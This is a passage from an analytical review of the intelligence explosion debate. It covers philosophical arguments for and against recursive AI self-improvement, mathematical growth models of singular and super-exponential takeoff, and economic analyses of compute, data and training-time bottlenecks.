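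How sharply growth accelerates depends on how much improvement a given amount of effort brings. If equal effort always brings equal gains, recalcitrance (the difficulty of making further improvements) is constant, and feeding the gains back into further improvement produces exponential growth. Self-sustaining acceleration requires more, such as increasing gains from the same effort. Yudkowsky describes the record as linear or moderately better than linear, which puts it close to the line between exponential growth and self-sustaining acceleration.

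Yudkowsky also admits that the comparison of time intervals is "incredibly oversimplified". We can learn little from three named fossils unless the steps between them were equally large. Competition among human ancestors may also have depended increasingly on brains, so a short period could have included a lot of selection. Yudkowsky answers that returns still can't have fallen very far, because mutations with tiny benefits usually disappear before they spread.

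Another objection is that humans owe most of their success to language, which lets knowledge build up across generations, and a species can acquire language only once. Yudkowsky replies that humans may have come only 1 percent of the way in sharing knowledge, since they cannot copy complete skills from one mind to another, as AI systems might. But he acknowledges that the first 1 percent could be worth more than the remaining 99 percent.

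Unlike the arguments from definitions, this one bears on likelihood. It is reasonable evidence that intelligence doesn't become drastically harder to improve somewhere below the human level, but much weaker evidence about what happens above that level, because the fossil record stops there.

### Thorstad's five reasons for doubt

Thorstad defines the singularity hypothesis in three parts: the quantity that grows is the general intelligence of self-improving artificial agents, its growth accelerates, and this growth causes a break in human history. By the time of the break, the agents are far more intelligent than people, typically by several orders of magnitude.

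Growth therefore has to be fast and long-lasting. A thousandfold increase takes almost 350 years at 2 percent a year, and 20 years even if the quantity doubles every two years. So most advocates have in mind growth that approaches infinity by a fixed date, and Thorstad warns that such curves make poor forecasts. A 1960 model fitted such a curve to world population and predicted an infinite number of people by 2026. Population growth slowed instead, and demographers now expect the total to level off at around 11 billion.

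He then gives five reasons to doubt that AI would grow as the hypothesis requires.

1. **Extraordinary claims need extraordinary evidence.** By "extraordinary", Thorstad means improbable before anyone considers the evidence for the claim.
2. **Good ideas become harder to find.** This is the "fishing out" effect, and Thorstad adds that AI researchers can't escape it. A cleverer angler still faces a pond with fewer easy fish.
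3. **Bottlenecks.** If nine tenths of a process becomes instantaneous and the rest stays as slow as before, the whole process gets ten times faster and no faster than that.
4. **Physical limits.** Transistors in the best chips are already only about ten times as wide as an atom. Packing in more of them risks overheating, and new chip factories cost billions of dollars.
5. **Intelligence grows more slowly than its inputs.** This is his argument from chess and similar tasks.

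Falling research productivity is the most important of these, but it doesn't settle whether acceleration could continue. Chip research became about eighteen times less productive, yet chips improved exponentially for over four decades because companies kept adding researchers and money. In an intelligence explosion, progress in AI would itself supply the additional researchers. Whether it would supply them fast enough to outweigh the growing difficulty of research depends on quantities that the fishing comparison doesn't include.

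The bottleneck example also allows for a great deal of acceleration. A year of research at ten times the normal speed would be an intelligence explosion as *Situational Awareness* defines it, though it would fall short of the many orders of magnitude in Thorstad's version. He says that some weaker economic claims about AI deserve serious consideration, so his paper shouldn't be read as an argument against every kind of acceleration.

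Thorstad then asks whether Chalmers and Bostrom overcome these doubts. He objects that Chalmers's comparison between Turing and an average person is a single observation from the very beginning of computing, when easy discoveries were plentiful. A skeptic can accept that returns were high then and still expect them to fall. The comparison also conflates intelligence with design ability. Many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than he was but unable to design a computer, and it isn't obvious that Turing's machines could design anything.

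These objections succeed against the arguments as Chalmers and Bostrom gave them. They don't show that an explosion is impossible, and Thorstad doesn't claim that they do. He concludes that the burden of proof is on advocates, and that people should give the hypothesis a low probability until advocates produce much better evidence.

How low a probability to give an intelligence explosion depends on the probability one starts with, which is harder to agree on than Thorstad suggests. Yudkowsky complained in 2013 that everyone who forecasts by comparison with past cases picks a different set of cases. Hanson compared AI with the arrival of agriculture, and Kurzweil compared it with decades of progress in computer chips. An online critic compared it with past beliefs in the coming of a new world, none of which came true. These comparisons give very different starting probabilities, and nobody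 has shown that any one of them is correct.

Chalmers argues that even a 1 percent chance of a singularity within a century would be enough reason for at least a hundred people to think hard about it now.

### Chollet and Yudkowsky on a mind and its surroundings

François Chollet made a more ambitious claim in his 2017 essay "The impossibility of intelligence explosion". Yudkowsky answered it passage by passage in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), published on the website of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI).

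Chollet argues mainly that intelligence depends on its situation. A human brain in an octopus's body might not survive more than a few days, and children who grow up without human contact never acquire language. A potential genius born 10,000 years ago would have had no books and few intellectual challenges. Chollet concludes that no one can make an agent arbitrarily intelligent by improving its brain alone, just as a faster conveyor belt alone doesn't make a factory more productive. He thinks civilization as a whole will create superhuman AI, and that a single AI will be no more able than a single person to build something better than itself.

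He also denies that general intelligence exists, citing the "no free lunch" theorem, a mathematical result about problem-solving methods. Averaged over every possible problem, no method does better than chance. Yudkowsky replies that the real world contains only some of the possible problems, and that they have patterns in them. He illustrates this with coin tosses. One rule always gives heads a 73 percent chance, which is perfect for one particular coin and bad for most others. A more general rule, due to Laplace, puts the chance of heads after M heads and N tails at

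(M + 1) / (M + N + 2)

After 150 heads and 75 tails, Laplace's rule gives about a 67 percent chance that the next toss is heads. The rule can estimate the bias of any coin, but if the tosses keep repeating heads, tails, tails, it only gives the proportion of heads, which is a third. A person would notice the pattern and predict every toss. So one method can be more general than another without working on every possible problem, and the theorem does not rule out a machine more general than a human.

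Chollet also asks why people with exceptionally high IQs haven't taken over the world. Yudkowsky answers that all human brains have much the same design, so the differences between people are weak evidence of what other designs could do. No chimpanzee, however clever, has built a rocket, but it would have been a mistake to infer from this that humans couldn't. He also cites AlphaGo Zero, a program that taught itself Go by playing against itself. In three days it surpassed what human players had learned over many generations, which was more than any one person could have rediscovered alone.

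AlphaGo Zero refutes the general claim that a single system can't outdo the accumulated knowledge of a civilization, but its relevance to AI research is less clear. A program can play Go as fast as its chips allow and use the rules to determine the winner immediately. But an AI testing whether a training method is better has to wait for a training run to finish.

Chollet's most persuasive evidence comes from existing feedback loops. Better manufacturing robots help make better manufacturing robots, and a larger empire has a larger army to expand with, but other parts of the system soon become bottlenecks. He thinks science has advanced at a steady pace, with no more progress in physics between 1950 and 2000 than in the half-century before. He says such systems can't achieve exponential progress in practice.

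Yudkowsky points out that the world economy has grown exponentially. This is a good counterexample to Chollet's claim, but exponential growth falls short of self-sustaining acceleration.

Yudkowsky largely agrees about the facts of recent science but disagrees about the cause. He blames bureaucracy and the need to educate every new person from scratch, neither of which would hold back software that can copy its knowledge. He also guesses that speeding up AI researchers' brains a thousandfold might make progress only 50 times faster because experiments would still be slow. These conjectures are reasonable, but he gives no measurements to support them.

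Chollet doesn't establish the claim in his title, that an intelligence explosion is impossible. His point that feedback loops usually run into bottlenecks still bears on how likely one is, and Yudkowsky's reply doesn't refute it. Yudkowsky set out only to test Chollet's arguments and doesn't claim to have made the whole case for an explosion.

### Capability and power

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor also stress a machine's surroundings, but they focus more on what happens after it becomes capable. Their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology* rejects "fast takeoff" scenarios and treats AI as a technology that people can keep under control. In a passage quoted by Wladawsky-Berger (2025), they propose splitting intelligence into "capability and power". Roughly, capability is what a system can do, and power is how much it can change in the world.

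A system can be very capable and still have little power. Narayanan and Kapoor expect people and organizations to keep most of the control even when AI is very advanced, and they think a growing share of human work will consist of directing and supervising it. In a Carnegie Endowment podcast episode, Kapoor argued that even a capable system needs human and institutional choices before it has real-world power. He also said that current AI systems are not technically on track to reach general intelligence. A follow-up, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, summarizes the thesis as a "long causal chain" between improvements in AI and their effects on society, because the benefits and risks arise only when someone uses the AI.

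This argument is mainly about consequences, since slow adoption elsewhere needn't slow progress inside an AI company. The path from development to use is unusually short when a company uses its own system for research. Narayanan and Kapoor say their essay states a worldview rather than defending a proposition, and they don't try to answer every opposing argument. Their distinction therefore does little to show that acceleration is impossible, or even unlikely, on technical grounds.

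People could make sustained acceleration less likely by keeping control of the chips, electricity and money that each round of improvement needs, because they could then refuse to supply the next round. An AI could be capable of designing its successor but unable to build it. That would be a defeater in Chalmers's sense, and of the kind he considered most likely.

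## Mathematical models of self-improvement

The philosophical arguments left open how much further improvement each improvement in AI would bring. Several economists, computer scientists and mathematicians have treated this as a number in an equation and worked out how AI would progress for different values. The equations show at which values the pattern of growth changes, but not what the actual value is.

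### The growth equation

Most recent models use some version of

dA/dt = k × A^p

A is the quantity that grows, usually algorithmic efficiency, and dA/dt is its speed of growth. The constant k scales that speed. The exponent p is an elasticity, meaning that if A rises by 1 percent, its speed of growth rises by about p percent.

Each doubling of A requires twice as large an increase as the last. If p is 1, A is also increasing twice as fast by then, so every doubling takes the same amount of time and growth is exponential. If p is below 1, the speed of increase less than doubles, so each doubling takes longer than the last. If p is above 1, each doubling takes less time.

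| Exponent p | When A doubles, its speed is multiplied by | Time for the next doubling, compared with the last | Shape of growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 2 times as long | linear |
| 0.5 | 1.41 | 1.41 times as long | quadratic |
| 1 | 2 | the same | exponential |
| 1.5 | 2.83 | 0.71 times as long | singular |
| 2 | 4 | half as long | singular |

Bostrom's formula fits this pattern. When recalcitrance falls, stays constant or rises in proportion to intelligence, the exponent settles at 2, 1 or 0.

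When p is above 1, each doubling takes a fixed fraction of the time the previous one took, so infinitely many doublings take a finite time. If p is 1.5 and the first doubling takes a year, all the doublings together take about 3.4 years. In this equation, then, any growth faster than exponential reaches a singularity, meaning it becomes infinite in a finite time.

Moravec (1999), in *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, modelled computers that produce the knowledge needed to speed up computers. He first assumed that each addition to knowledge multiplies computing power, but called this "surely too optimistic" because new knowledge often makes older knowledge obsolete. He then assumed that the power of each computer and the number of computers each rise only in proportion to knowledge. Total computing power is then the square of knowledge, and it still becomes infinite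 in a finite time. If total computing power rises only in proportion to knowledge, growth is exponential.

Moravec (2003) later showed in *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* that any exponent p above 1 is enough to produce a singularity, although it moves further away as p gets closer to 1. If p is 1.01 and the first doubling takes a year, the singularity is about 145 years away.

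### How AI researchers raise the exponent

The usual way to derive p starts from Jones's 1995 theory of economic growth, which in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* takes the form

dA/dt = δ × L^λ × A^(1−β)

L is the amount of research labour and δ is the productivity of each researcher. λ measures the gain from having more people work in parallel. If λ is 0.8, doubling the number of researchers makes progress 74 percent faster. β measures how fast ideas get harder to find as A rises.

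With a fixed number of researchers, the exponent on A is 1 − β, which is below 1, so growth is slower than exponential. Jones explained the steady exponential growth of technology by including a growing population that supplied more researchers over time.

AI could supply them instead. As in other models of a labour explosion, the amount of AI labour is C × A, where C is the compute available for research. Putting C × A in place of L gives

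dA/dt = δ × (C × A)^λ × A^(1−β) = (δ × C^λ) × A^(1+λ−β)

If the stock of chips doesn't change, the part in brackets is constant and plays the role of k. The exponent is therefore

p = 1 + λ − β

The exponent p is above 1 exactly when λ is greater than β, or equivalently when the ratio r = λ/β is greater than 1. It can also be written as p = 1 + β(r − 1). For example, if λ is 1 and β is 0.5, then r is 2 and p is 1.5. Ord uses the letter r for the exponent, while most other writers use it for the ratio, which causes some confusion. The two numbers usually differ, but one is above 1 exactly when the other is.

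For A to keep growing at the same percentage rate, L^λ has to rise as fast as A^β, so the ratio r is the number of doublings of efficiency that each doubling of labour can support. Each doubling of efficiency also doubles the AI labour. If r is above 1, that extra labour is enough for more than one further doubling at the old pace, so growth speeds up.

Suppose λ is 0.8 and the first doubling of efficiency takes six months. If β is 1, r is 0.8 and the first ten doublings take about ten years. If β is 0.8, r is 1 and they take five years. If β is 0.4, r is 2 and they take 23 months, and the singularity follows less than two months later.

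Cunningham and colleagues reach the same threshold by adding up feedback loops. In their model, efficiency affects further progress directly, with an elasticity of 1 − β, and through the AI labour it makes available, with an elasticity of λ. Growth accelerates if these elasticities add up to more than 1.

While r determines whether growth is singular, the date depends on β as well. Li, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *The Singularity Has a Distribution*, give the time to infinity as

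1 / (β × (r − 1) × g)

where g is the growth rate at the start, about 0.154 per month for a quantity that is doubling every 4.5 months. They illustrate the formula with the central estimates from Chan and colleagues' paper, which are 1.40 for λ and 1.01 for β, so r is about 1.39. Infinity is then just under 17 months away. If λ and β were both half as large, r would be the same but the wait would be twice as long. Li and colleagues don't offer these dates as forecasts.

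A λ of 1.40 is also surprisingly high. It means that doubling research labour makes progress 2.6 times as fast. Ord, however, takes λ to be at most 1 because researchers get in each other's way. If λ were 1 and β stayed at 1.01, r would be 0.99 and growth would be slightly slower than exponential.

### What the threshold takes for granted

The derivation assumes that AI does all the research. People still do much of it today, so r has to be higher for progress to accelerate. Suppose human and AI labour add up, the number of people is fixed, and AI makes up a share s of the total. A 1 percent rise in efficiency then raises total labour by only s percent, so progress accelerates when s × r, rather than r alone, is above 1. If r is 1.386, AI has to supply at least 72 percent of the labour. Below that share, the percentage rate of progress would fall even though r is above 1, unless the company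 hired more people or bought more chips.

The derivation also requires labour to be the only input that matters. A shortage of anything hard to replace, such as compute for experiments, would weaken the loop. λ and β must also stay constant as efficiency rises. Cunningham and colleagues don't assume that they do, and expect that AI may go through "growth spurts", in which progress accelerates by itself for a while and then stops doing so.

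Diminishing returns of the kind in Jones's equation never stop progress. Even if r is well below 1, A keeps growing, more and more slowly, and eventually passes every finite level. So we can't infer from r whether there is a ceiling or where it might be.

Li and colleagues use the equation to ask what would happen if a company moved some of its AI researchers to other work, such as safety. Moving a constant share delays the singularity but doesn't prevent it. With λ at 1.40, moving half of the researchers makes the wait 2.6 times as long. To slow growth from singular to exponential, the company would have to move a rising share, reaching 47 percent when efficiency is ten times its starting level and 85 percent when it is a thousand times. Li and colleagues also construct an example in which growth slows to exponential but safety research still falls further and further behind.

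### Faster than exponential, but never infinite

Raising A to a power is convenient, but there is no strong reason to think that AI progress follows this particular formula. Ord therefore lets the speed of growth be any function f(A) that stays positive. The time needed for a small gain dA is dA/f(A), so the time to reach infinity is the sum of all these small times:

time to infinity = ∫ dA / f(A), from the starting level upwards without end

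Growth is singular if this integral is finite. It is super-exponential if f(A)/A, the percentage growth rate, rises above every fixed level. Those are different conditions, and some functions meet only the one for super-exponential growth. Ord's main example is

dA/dt = A × log A

Here the percentage growth rate is log A, which rises by the same amount each time A doubles. Successive doubling times are roughly proportional to 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on. If the first doubling takes a year, ten take 2.9 years, a hundred take 5.2 and a thousand take 7.5. With enough doublings, the total exceeds any number of years, so A is finite on every date.

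Moravec had found the same kind of growth in 2003, using 1 + log x in place of the plain logarithm, and called the result "vastly fast". He also found that squaring the logarithm restores the singularity.

Ord suggests how such a formula could arise. If there are A AI researchers, and each one's contribution rises with the logarithm of A because they learn a little from each other, total progress is proportional to A × log A. This gives super-exponential growth without a singularity, but almost any change to the exponent of A would prevent it. A^0.99 × log A eventually grows more slowly than exponentially, and A^1.01 × log A leads to a singularity. The formula would be only a curiosity if there were no other way to get this kind of growth.

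### Improvement that comes in steps

The more important part of Ord's analysis concerns the delay before an improvement can speed up research. The growth equation has no such delay. In practice, an improved AI system has to be finished before it can help with the next one, so progress comes in rounds.

Under the equation dA/dt = A², with A starting at 1 and time in years, A reaches infinity after exactly one year. If A instead grows in year-long rounds, each adding A², it goes from 1 to 2, then 6, 42, 1,806 and 3,263,442. This is extremely fast, but A is still finite after five years, because only five rounds have happened and each has added a finite amount. As long as rounds have a fixed length, A stays finite at any given time under any rule that adds a finite amount per round.

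A singularity is possible only if the rounds get shorter. Let T₁, T₂, T₃ and so on be the generation times of successive rounds, and let ΔA₁, ΔA₂, ΔA₃ and so on be the gains in those rounds. Ord's theorem is that growth is singular if and only if both of these conditions hold:

- T₁ + T₂ + T₃ + … is finite.
- ΔA₁ + ΔA₂ + ΔA₃ + … grows without limit.

Ord calls the condition on gains the "boundlessness condition" and the condition on time the "Zeno condition", after the Greek philosopher whose paradoxes involve fitting infinitely many steps into a finite distance or time.

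To prove this, first suppose the generation times add up to infinity. Then only finitely many rounds finish by any given date, and finitely many finite gains can't make A infinite. If the gains add up to a finite total, A stays finite even after infinitely many rounds. If the generation times add up to a finite total and the gains add up to infinity, infinitely many rounds finish by some finite date, and A passes every finite level before that date.

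Growth that far exceeds one condition but narrowly misses the other is not singular. In one of Ord's examples, round n takes 1/n years and multiplies A by 2^A. Starting from 1, A has 620 digits after four rounds, which take a little over two years. This growth isn't singular, because the total time, 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + …, has no finite sum. In another example, round n takes 1/n^1.01 years and adds 1/n to A. This growth is singular, but the singularity is about 100 years away, and after 60 years A has risen by less than 100. Whether growth is singular is therefore a poor guide to how alarming it would be within anyone's lifetime.

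The theorem also shows why doubling times can mislead. In the example with yearly rounds, A doubles almost 11 times in the fifth round, or about once every 34 days. The doubling time keeps falling towards zero, which looks like an approaching singularity, but each round still takes a year.

### Solomonoff's computers with a minimum time per doubling

Solomonoff's example, in which AI researchers speed up the computers they run on, satisfies both conditions of the theorem. In Ord's version, speed doubles after 24 months, then after another 12, then another 6, and so on, reaching infinity at month 48.

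Suppose instead that no doubling can take less than one month, perhaps because the researchers need that long to make and install new machines.

| Doubling | Speed compared with the start | Month when it ends, no minimum | Month when it ends, one-month minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 24 | 24 |
| 2 | 4 | 36 | 36 |
| 3 | 8 | 42 | 42 |
| 4 | 16 | 45 | 45 |
| 5 | 32 | 46.5 | 46.5 |
| 6 | 64 | 47.25 | 47.5 |
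| 7 | 128 | 47.63 | 48.5 |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | two minutes before month 48 | 61.5 |

The two versions are identical for almost four years. From month 46.5, the version with a minimum grows exponentially forever, with speed doubling every month and so rising about 4,000-fold every year.

Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, assumed that the cost of computing normally halves every four years, and that it would halve in two years once there were as many artificial computer scientists as human ones. From then on, steady spending buys more artificial researchers, who make computing cheaper, so the same money buys still more of them. At the spending he considered likely, the number of researchers reaches infinity in about 11 years. Raising spending a hundredfold, from the lowest to the highest of the three rates he tried, only shortens the wait from just over 21 years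 to under five. Solomonoff wrote that such infinities usually show that the equations are breaking down, and predicted only that the scientific community would grow at least 100-fold in those 11 years.

Moravec later showed that speed doesn't have to double in every generation. According to Ord, it is enough if the machines of generation n are n² times as fast as those of the first, but not if they are only n times as fast.

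Software might similarly shorten its own rounds of improvement. In *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Eth and Davidson (2025) point out that better algorithms have historically made AI experiments and training runs more efficient, so the runs might keep getting shorter as AI improves. This is a good answer to the objection that training takes too long for progress to accelerate. It doesn't support singular growth, which would require the time per round to keep shrinking towards zero, and Ord notes that Eth and Davidson don't suggest that this could happen.

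Growth can still be faster than exponential with a minimum time. Li and colleagues add a fixed delay to Jones's equation, so that an improvement enlarges the AI workforce only some months later. This removes the singularity, and the proof is much like Ord's. With a three-month delay, the size of the workforce during any three-month stretch depends on efficiency by the time the stretch began, which is finite, so efficiency is still finite when the stretch ends. But with r at 1.386, the total number of doublings would double about every 6.4 months in the long run.

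The two results differ because each round in the Solomonoff example produces one doubling, while in the model by Li and colleagues a bigger workforce achieves more in each round. Which is more realistic depends on whether a million AI researchers could get much more out of a three-month training cycle than a thousand could. Ord finds it plausible that each round would multiply A by about the same factor, but gives no measurements.

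### An explosion in phases

Ord combines a minimum generation time with a ceiling on A to sketch how a real intelligence explosion might go. The last column of the table adds an invented example in which each round raises A by 20 percent. The first round takes 12 months, and each later round is 10 percent shorter than the one before, down to a minimum of one month. The ceiling is a million times the starting level.

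| Phase | What happens | Shape of growth | In the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | People do the research | exponential | 20 percent a year |
| 1 | AI takes over more of the work and shortens the rounds | super-exponential | A rises about 80-fold in nine years |
| 2 | Rounds can't get any shorter | exponential, but much faster | A rises almost ninefold a year for about four years |
| 3 | A approaches its ceiling | flattening out | A levels off near a million |

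A would reach infinity after ten years without the minimum and the ceiling. When both are included, a curve that rises to infinity at a finite time still fits phase 1 perfectly but is useless afterwards. In this example, most of the rise also happens after the acceleration has ended, since A grows 80-fold while growth is speeding up and several thousandfold in the steady phase that follows.

To produce the plateau, Ord subtracts a term that is tiny at first and catches up with growth near the ceiling. For exponential growth towards a ceiling K, the equation becomes

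dA/dt = kA − kA²/K

When A is 1 percent of its ceiling K, it grows at 99 percent of its full percentage rate. The rate falls to half its full value when A reaches half of K, and to a tenth when A reaches 90 percent of K. In the example, A would still be growing at 99 percent of its full rate about two years before it reached half of K, so there might be little warning of a slowdown.

### Why measurements can't settle whether growth is singular

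Researchers could try to measure p directly by checking whether a 1 percent rise in efficiency speeds up progress by more than 1 percent. Ord warns that this can't confirm or rule out a singularity. Both the integral and the theorem depend on what happens as A grows without limit, and measurements cover only a short range. If p is 1.4 until A reaches 1,000 and 0.9 from then on, the early data exactly match a curve that leads to a singularity, but the singularity never arrives. If the order is reversed, growth appears to be fading until A reaches 1,000, then accelerates toward a singularity.

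A small error in the estimated exponent can also change whether a model predicts a singularity. Growth becomes infinite in finite time with an exponent of 1.01 but not with an exponent of 1, yet after ten doublings the doubling times differ by only 7 percent. Measurements of AI progress are much too rough to detect that difference.

Li and colleagues calculated how long it would take to tell accelerating growth from steady growth under ideal conditions. In their model, improvements arrive at random times, each multiplies A by the same factor, and they arrive more often as A rises. The observer sees every improvement and knows both the initial rate and exactly how much faster improvements would come if growth were accelerating. The observer must decide which kind of growth it is, with at most a 5 percent chance of error either way.

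If each improvement raises A by 1 percent, the observer needs 130 of them. When growth is accelerating, that takes 6.6 months on average and leaves about ten months before the singularity. If each improvement doubles A, the observer needs only nine, but they take more than 17 months on average and leave less than two months. Doubling also makes the date of the singularity much less certain. With r known exactly, 90 percent of simulated explosions reach the singularity between 15.5 and 17.9 months with 1 percent improvements, and between 9.7 and 31.9 months with doublings.

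Nobody has such an ideal view of AI research. Li and colleagues note that outsiders see papers, experiments and new models but can't directly count effective ideas. The test also starts when the acceleration begins, but a real observer wouldn't know when that was.

Ord still treats a measured elasticity above 1 as some evidence for an explosion, and one below 1 as some evidence against. He would also look at whether the elasticity is rising or falling, and at how quickly and how far generation times can shrink. Engineers may be able to say something about generation times in advance, because much of each round is training and testing, which they can time.

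## Economic theory: bottlenecks, several feedback loops and ceilings

The simplest growth equations include only AI researchers as an input. AI research also needs data, chips for experiments and, so far, people. If AI labour became a thousand times more plentiful while these other inputs stayed the same, research might run a thousand times faster or only twice as fast. Economists have studied this kind of problem for decades, mostly in factories and whole economies.

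### Weak links

If kneading makes up half the cost of a loaf and baking the other half, a machine that cuts the cost of kneading by 90 percent makes the loaf 45 percent cheaper. Free kneading would make it 50 percent cheaper, and after that only cheaper baking could lower the cost further. In what economists call the Baumol effect, tasks that improve slowly take up a growing share of total cost, until they determine the overall rate of improvement.

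Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones applied the idea to AI in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2017), which works out when automation could make economic growth accelerate. According to Tadepalli, they emphasize full automation as the condition for explosive growth because of the Baumol effect. Rapid progress in some tasks can't keep the whole economy accelerating while other essential tasks lag behind. Charles Jones, whose 1995 theory supplies the growth equation in most models of self-improvement, returned to the subject in 2026, in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, and in a paper with Christopher Tonetti subtitled *How Weak Links Tame the Growth Explosion*. The weak links are the essential tasks that lag behind, which limit the gains from improving the others.

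AI systems can have weak links inside them too. Cunningham and colleagues describe a system that depends on two algorithms, only one of which AI can improve. If each uses half the compute, perfecting one at most doubles the system's efficiency. Progress would be fast at first, then stall until AI learned to improve the other algorithm. Some algorithms also have little room for improvement. Code that already uses 50 percent of a chip's capacity can become at most twice as fast.

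Weak links limit how much a given level of automation can speed up a process, but that limit may be high. Thorstad's process became ten times faster with 90 percent of it automated, and would become a hundred times faster at 99 percent.

### The elasticity of substitution

How much a scarce input limits research depends on how easily other inputs can replace it. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, the percentage by which a firm raises its use of one input relative to another when the first becomes 1 percent cheaper relative to the second. If the elasticity is 0.5 and bakers' wages halve while ovens cost the same, a bakery will employ about 41 percent more bakers per oven. If the elasticity is 0, it will employ the same number per oven as before.

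In AI research, the argument is mostly about AI labour, L, and compute for experiments, K. Suppose both equal 1 today, they have equal weight, and the elasticity is one half. The standard formula is then

1 / research output = ½ × 1/L + ½ × 1/K

Output starts at 1. With ten times as much AI labour, the right-hand side is 0.05 + 0.5, so output is 1.82. With unlimited AI labour, the first term vanishes and output is 2. A company with unlimited AI researchers would do research only twice as fast as before until it got more chips.

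For other values of the elasticity, σ, the formula becomes

research output = (½ × L^ρ + ½ × K^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = 1 − 1/σ

The table keeps compute fixed and shows how many times faster research becomes.

| Elasticity of substitution | 10 times the AI labour | 1,000 times | 1,000,000 times | Unlimited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.71 | 2.4 | 4.9 | 5.6 | 5.7 |
| 0.83 | 2.8 | 10.4 | 23.6 | 32 |
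| 1 | 3.2 | 31.6 | 1,000 | no limit |
| 2 | 4.3 | 266 | about 250,000 | no limit |

There is a maximum speed if and only if the elasticity is below 1. An elasticity of 2 implies, oddly, that a company with no compute for experiments could still do research at a quarter of today's pace by thinking alone.

### Whether compute would hold back AI researchers

The research organisation Epoch AI argued that a shortage of compute would end a software intelligence explosion before efficiency had risen tenfold. It assumed a low elasticity of substitution between labour and capital, 0.7, borrowed from one estimate for American factories.

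In a reply for Forethought, *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Tom Davidson calculates that Epoch's figure implies a maximum research speed of about six times today's pace, and that economists' other estimates imply a maximum between about 2 and 100 times today's pace. Research would begin to slow down as it approached the maximum, because new ideas would need more and more experiments.

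Davidson gives reasons to doubt that these estimates apply to AI research. They come from data in which labour per unit of capital varies only about twofold, whereas an intelligence explosion would change it by many factors of ten. They also measure the effect of more workers, not cleverer or faster ones. In one survey, eight AI researchers guessed how much faster AI would progress if every researcher were as good as the best one at their company instead of the median one. Their median answer was sixfold. Estimates over longer periods also tend to be higher, perhaps because firms eventually redesign production around whatever has become plentiful. Davidson suggests that fast-thinking AI systems could do this in days or weeks.

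The first of these points weakens the evidence from factories without providing better evidence about AI, and the survey consists of eight people's guesses. Davidson's argument about experiments is more persuasive. Researchers need compute to run experiments, and if algorithms become twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many experiments on models of a given ability. Both inputs then grow with efficiency. In the formula, doubling L and K together doubles output whatever the elasticity, so there is no longer a maximum speed.

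Sceptics can answer that only experiments close in size to the largest models are really informative. If each takes 1 percent of a company's compute, the company can run only a hundred at a time, however efficient its algorithms are. Davidson replies that results from small experiments may carry over to large models. He adds that the largest training runs have grown much faster than the world's stock of AI chips over the past ten years, so the world can now run fewer experiments of nearly that size. If such large experiments were essential, algorithmic progress should have slowed. This is a good argument against a strict bottleneck, although AI companies were also hiring quickly, which could have hidden a milder one.

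The appendix to Cunningham and colleagues' paper describes another way that compute could limit progress. Some evidence suggests that algorithmic advances have helped large models much more than small ones. In an extreme version of this pattern, a model's capability equals its training compute multiplied by the quality of its algorithms, but quality above the level of compute has no effect. If compute is 100, raising quality from 10 to 100 raises capability from 1,000 to 10,000, but raising quality further to 1,000 adds nothing. Cunningham and colleagues also suggest a more hopeful explanation for the evidence, that researchers may have looked for algorithms that suit large models because they expected to have more compute every year.

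Another dispute is over what the formula implies about AI companies today. With equal weights and an elasticity of 0.5, a company that lost nine tenths of its researchers would slow to 18 percent of its current pace, but one that had ten times as many would reach only 182 percent. Today's mix of researchers and chips would have to be almost exactly at the point where losing researchers becomes much more harmful than adding them is helpful. That would be a strange coincidence if the mix were arbitrary, but less so if companies choose it to avoid wasting money on either input.

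The equal weights are only a convenient assumption. In a company that spends its research budget efficiently, each input's share of spending shows how much an extra 1 percent of that input would contribute. Tadepalli cites an estimate that compute accounts for about two thirds of AI research spending. If compute has that weight and the elasticity is 0.5, unlimited AI labour would make research only 50 percent faster. At an elasticity of 0.83, the maximum speed would be less than 8 times today's pace, compared with 32 times under equal weights.

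That matters because Davidson thinks the elasticity is most likely between 0.83 and 1, largely because a maximum speed below 10 seems implausible and one below 30 somewhat implausible. Davidson bases these judgements on conversations with AI researchers about what they could do with abundant labour, such as running smaller experiments, designing them better and stopping unpromising ones early. With a larger weight on compute, the same judgements would require a higher elasticity. Empirical estimates of the elasticity in AI research itself fall both above and below 1.

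Overall, Davidson estimates a 10 to 40 percent chance that a software intelligence explosion happens despite compute bottlenecks. Here the term means that effective training compute (training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency) rises at least 100,000-fold in under a year without new hardware. In his preferred range, compute makes little difference until AI labour has grown about 100,000-fold. He calls the numbers very tentative.

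Data could also be a bottleneck. Cunningham and colleagues cite Beren Millidge, who argues that "most algorithmic progress is data progress". Filtering bad text out of a training set probably gives a one-time gain. Developers may find it easier to keep producing tasks for a model to practise on, especially if AI can help create them.

### Training time as a brake

Even with enough compute, an AI company has to wait for its models to train. Forethought estimates that training a leading model takes three months. If that never got shorter, there would be four rounds of improvement a year, and each would have to multiply effective training compute almost 18-fold to meet Davidson's definition. If training took one month, twelve rounds of 2.6-fold gains would be enough. For comparison, Forethought estimated that effective training compute was doubling every three months in early 2025, including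 the contribution of additional chips.

If better algorithms double training efficiency, a company can train either an equally capable model in half the time or a more capable model in the same time. Fine-tuning, which means training a finished model a little further, takes much less time but leaves most of the model unchanged.

Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* argues that progress could also be delayed because a larger AI workforce can't speed up experiments that have to be done one after another.

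Training time mainly limits how sudden an explosion could be, because progress can accelerate even through rounds of fixed length.

### Software, chip technology and chip production

Software is only one of three things AI could improve. In what Forethought calls the chip technology loop, AI does the research and design work of companies such as Nvidia and TSMC. In the chip production loop, AI and robots mine and transport the raw materials, and build and run the factories.

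| Loop | Main delay | Chance that it accelerates alone | Chance when combined with the loops above it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | about three months to train a model | 50% | – |
| Chip technology | many months to adapt factories and make new chips | 65% | 75% |
| Chip production | years to build factories | 80% | 90% |

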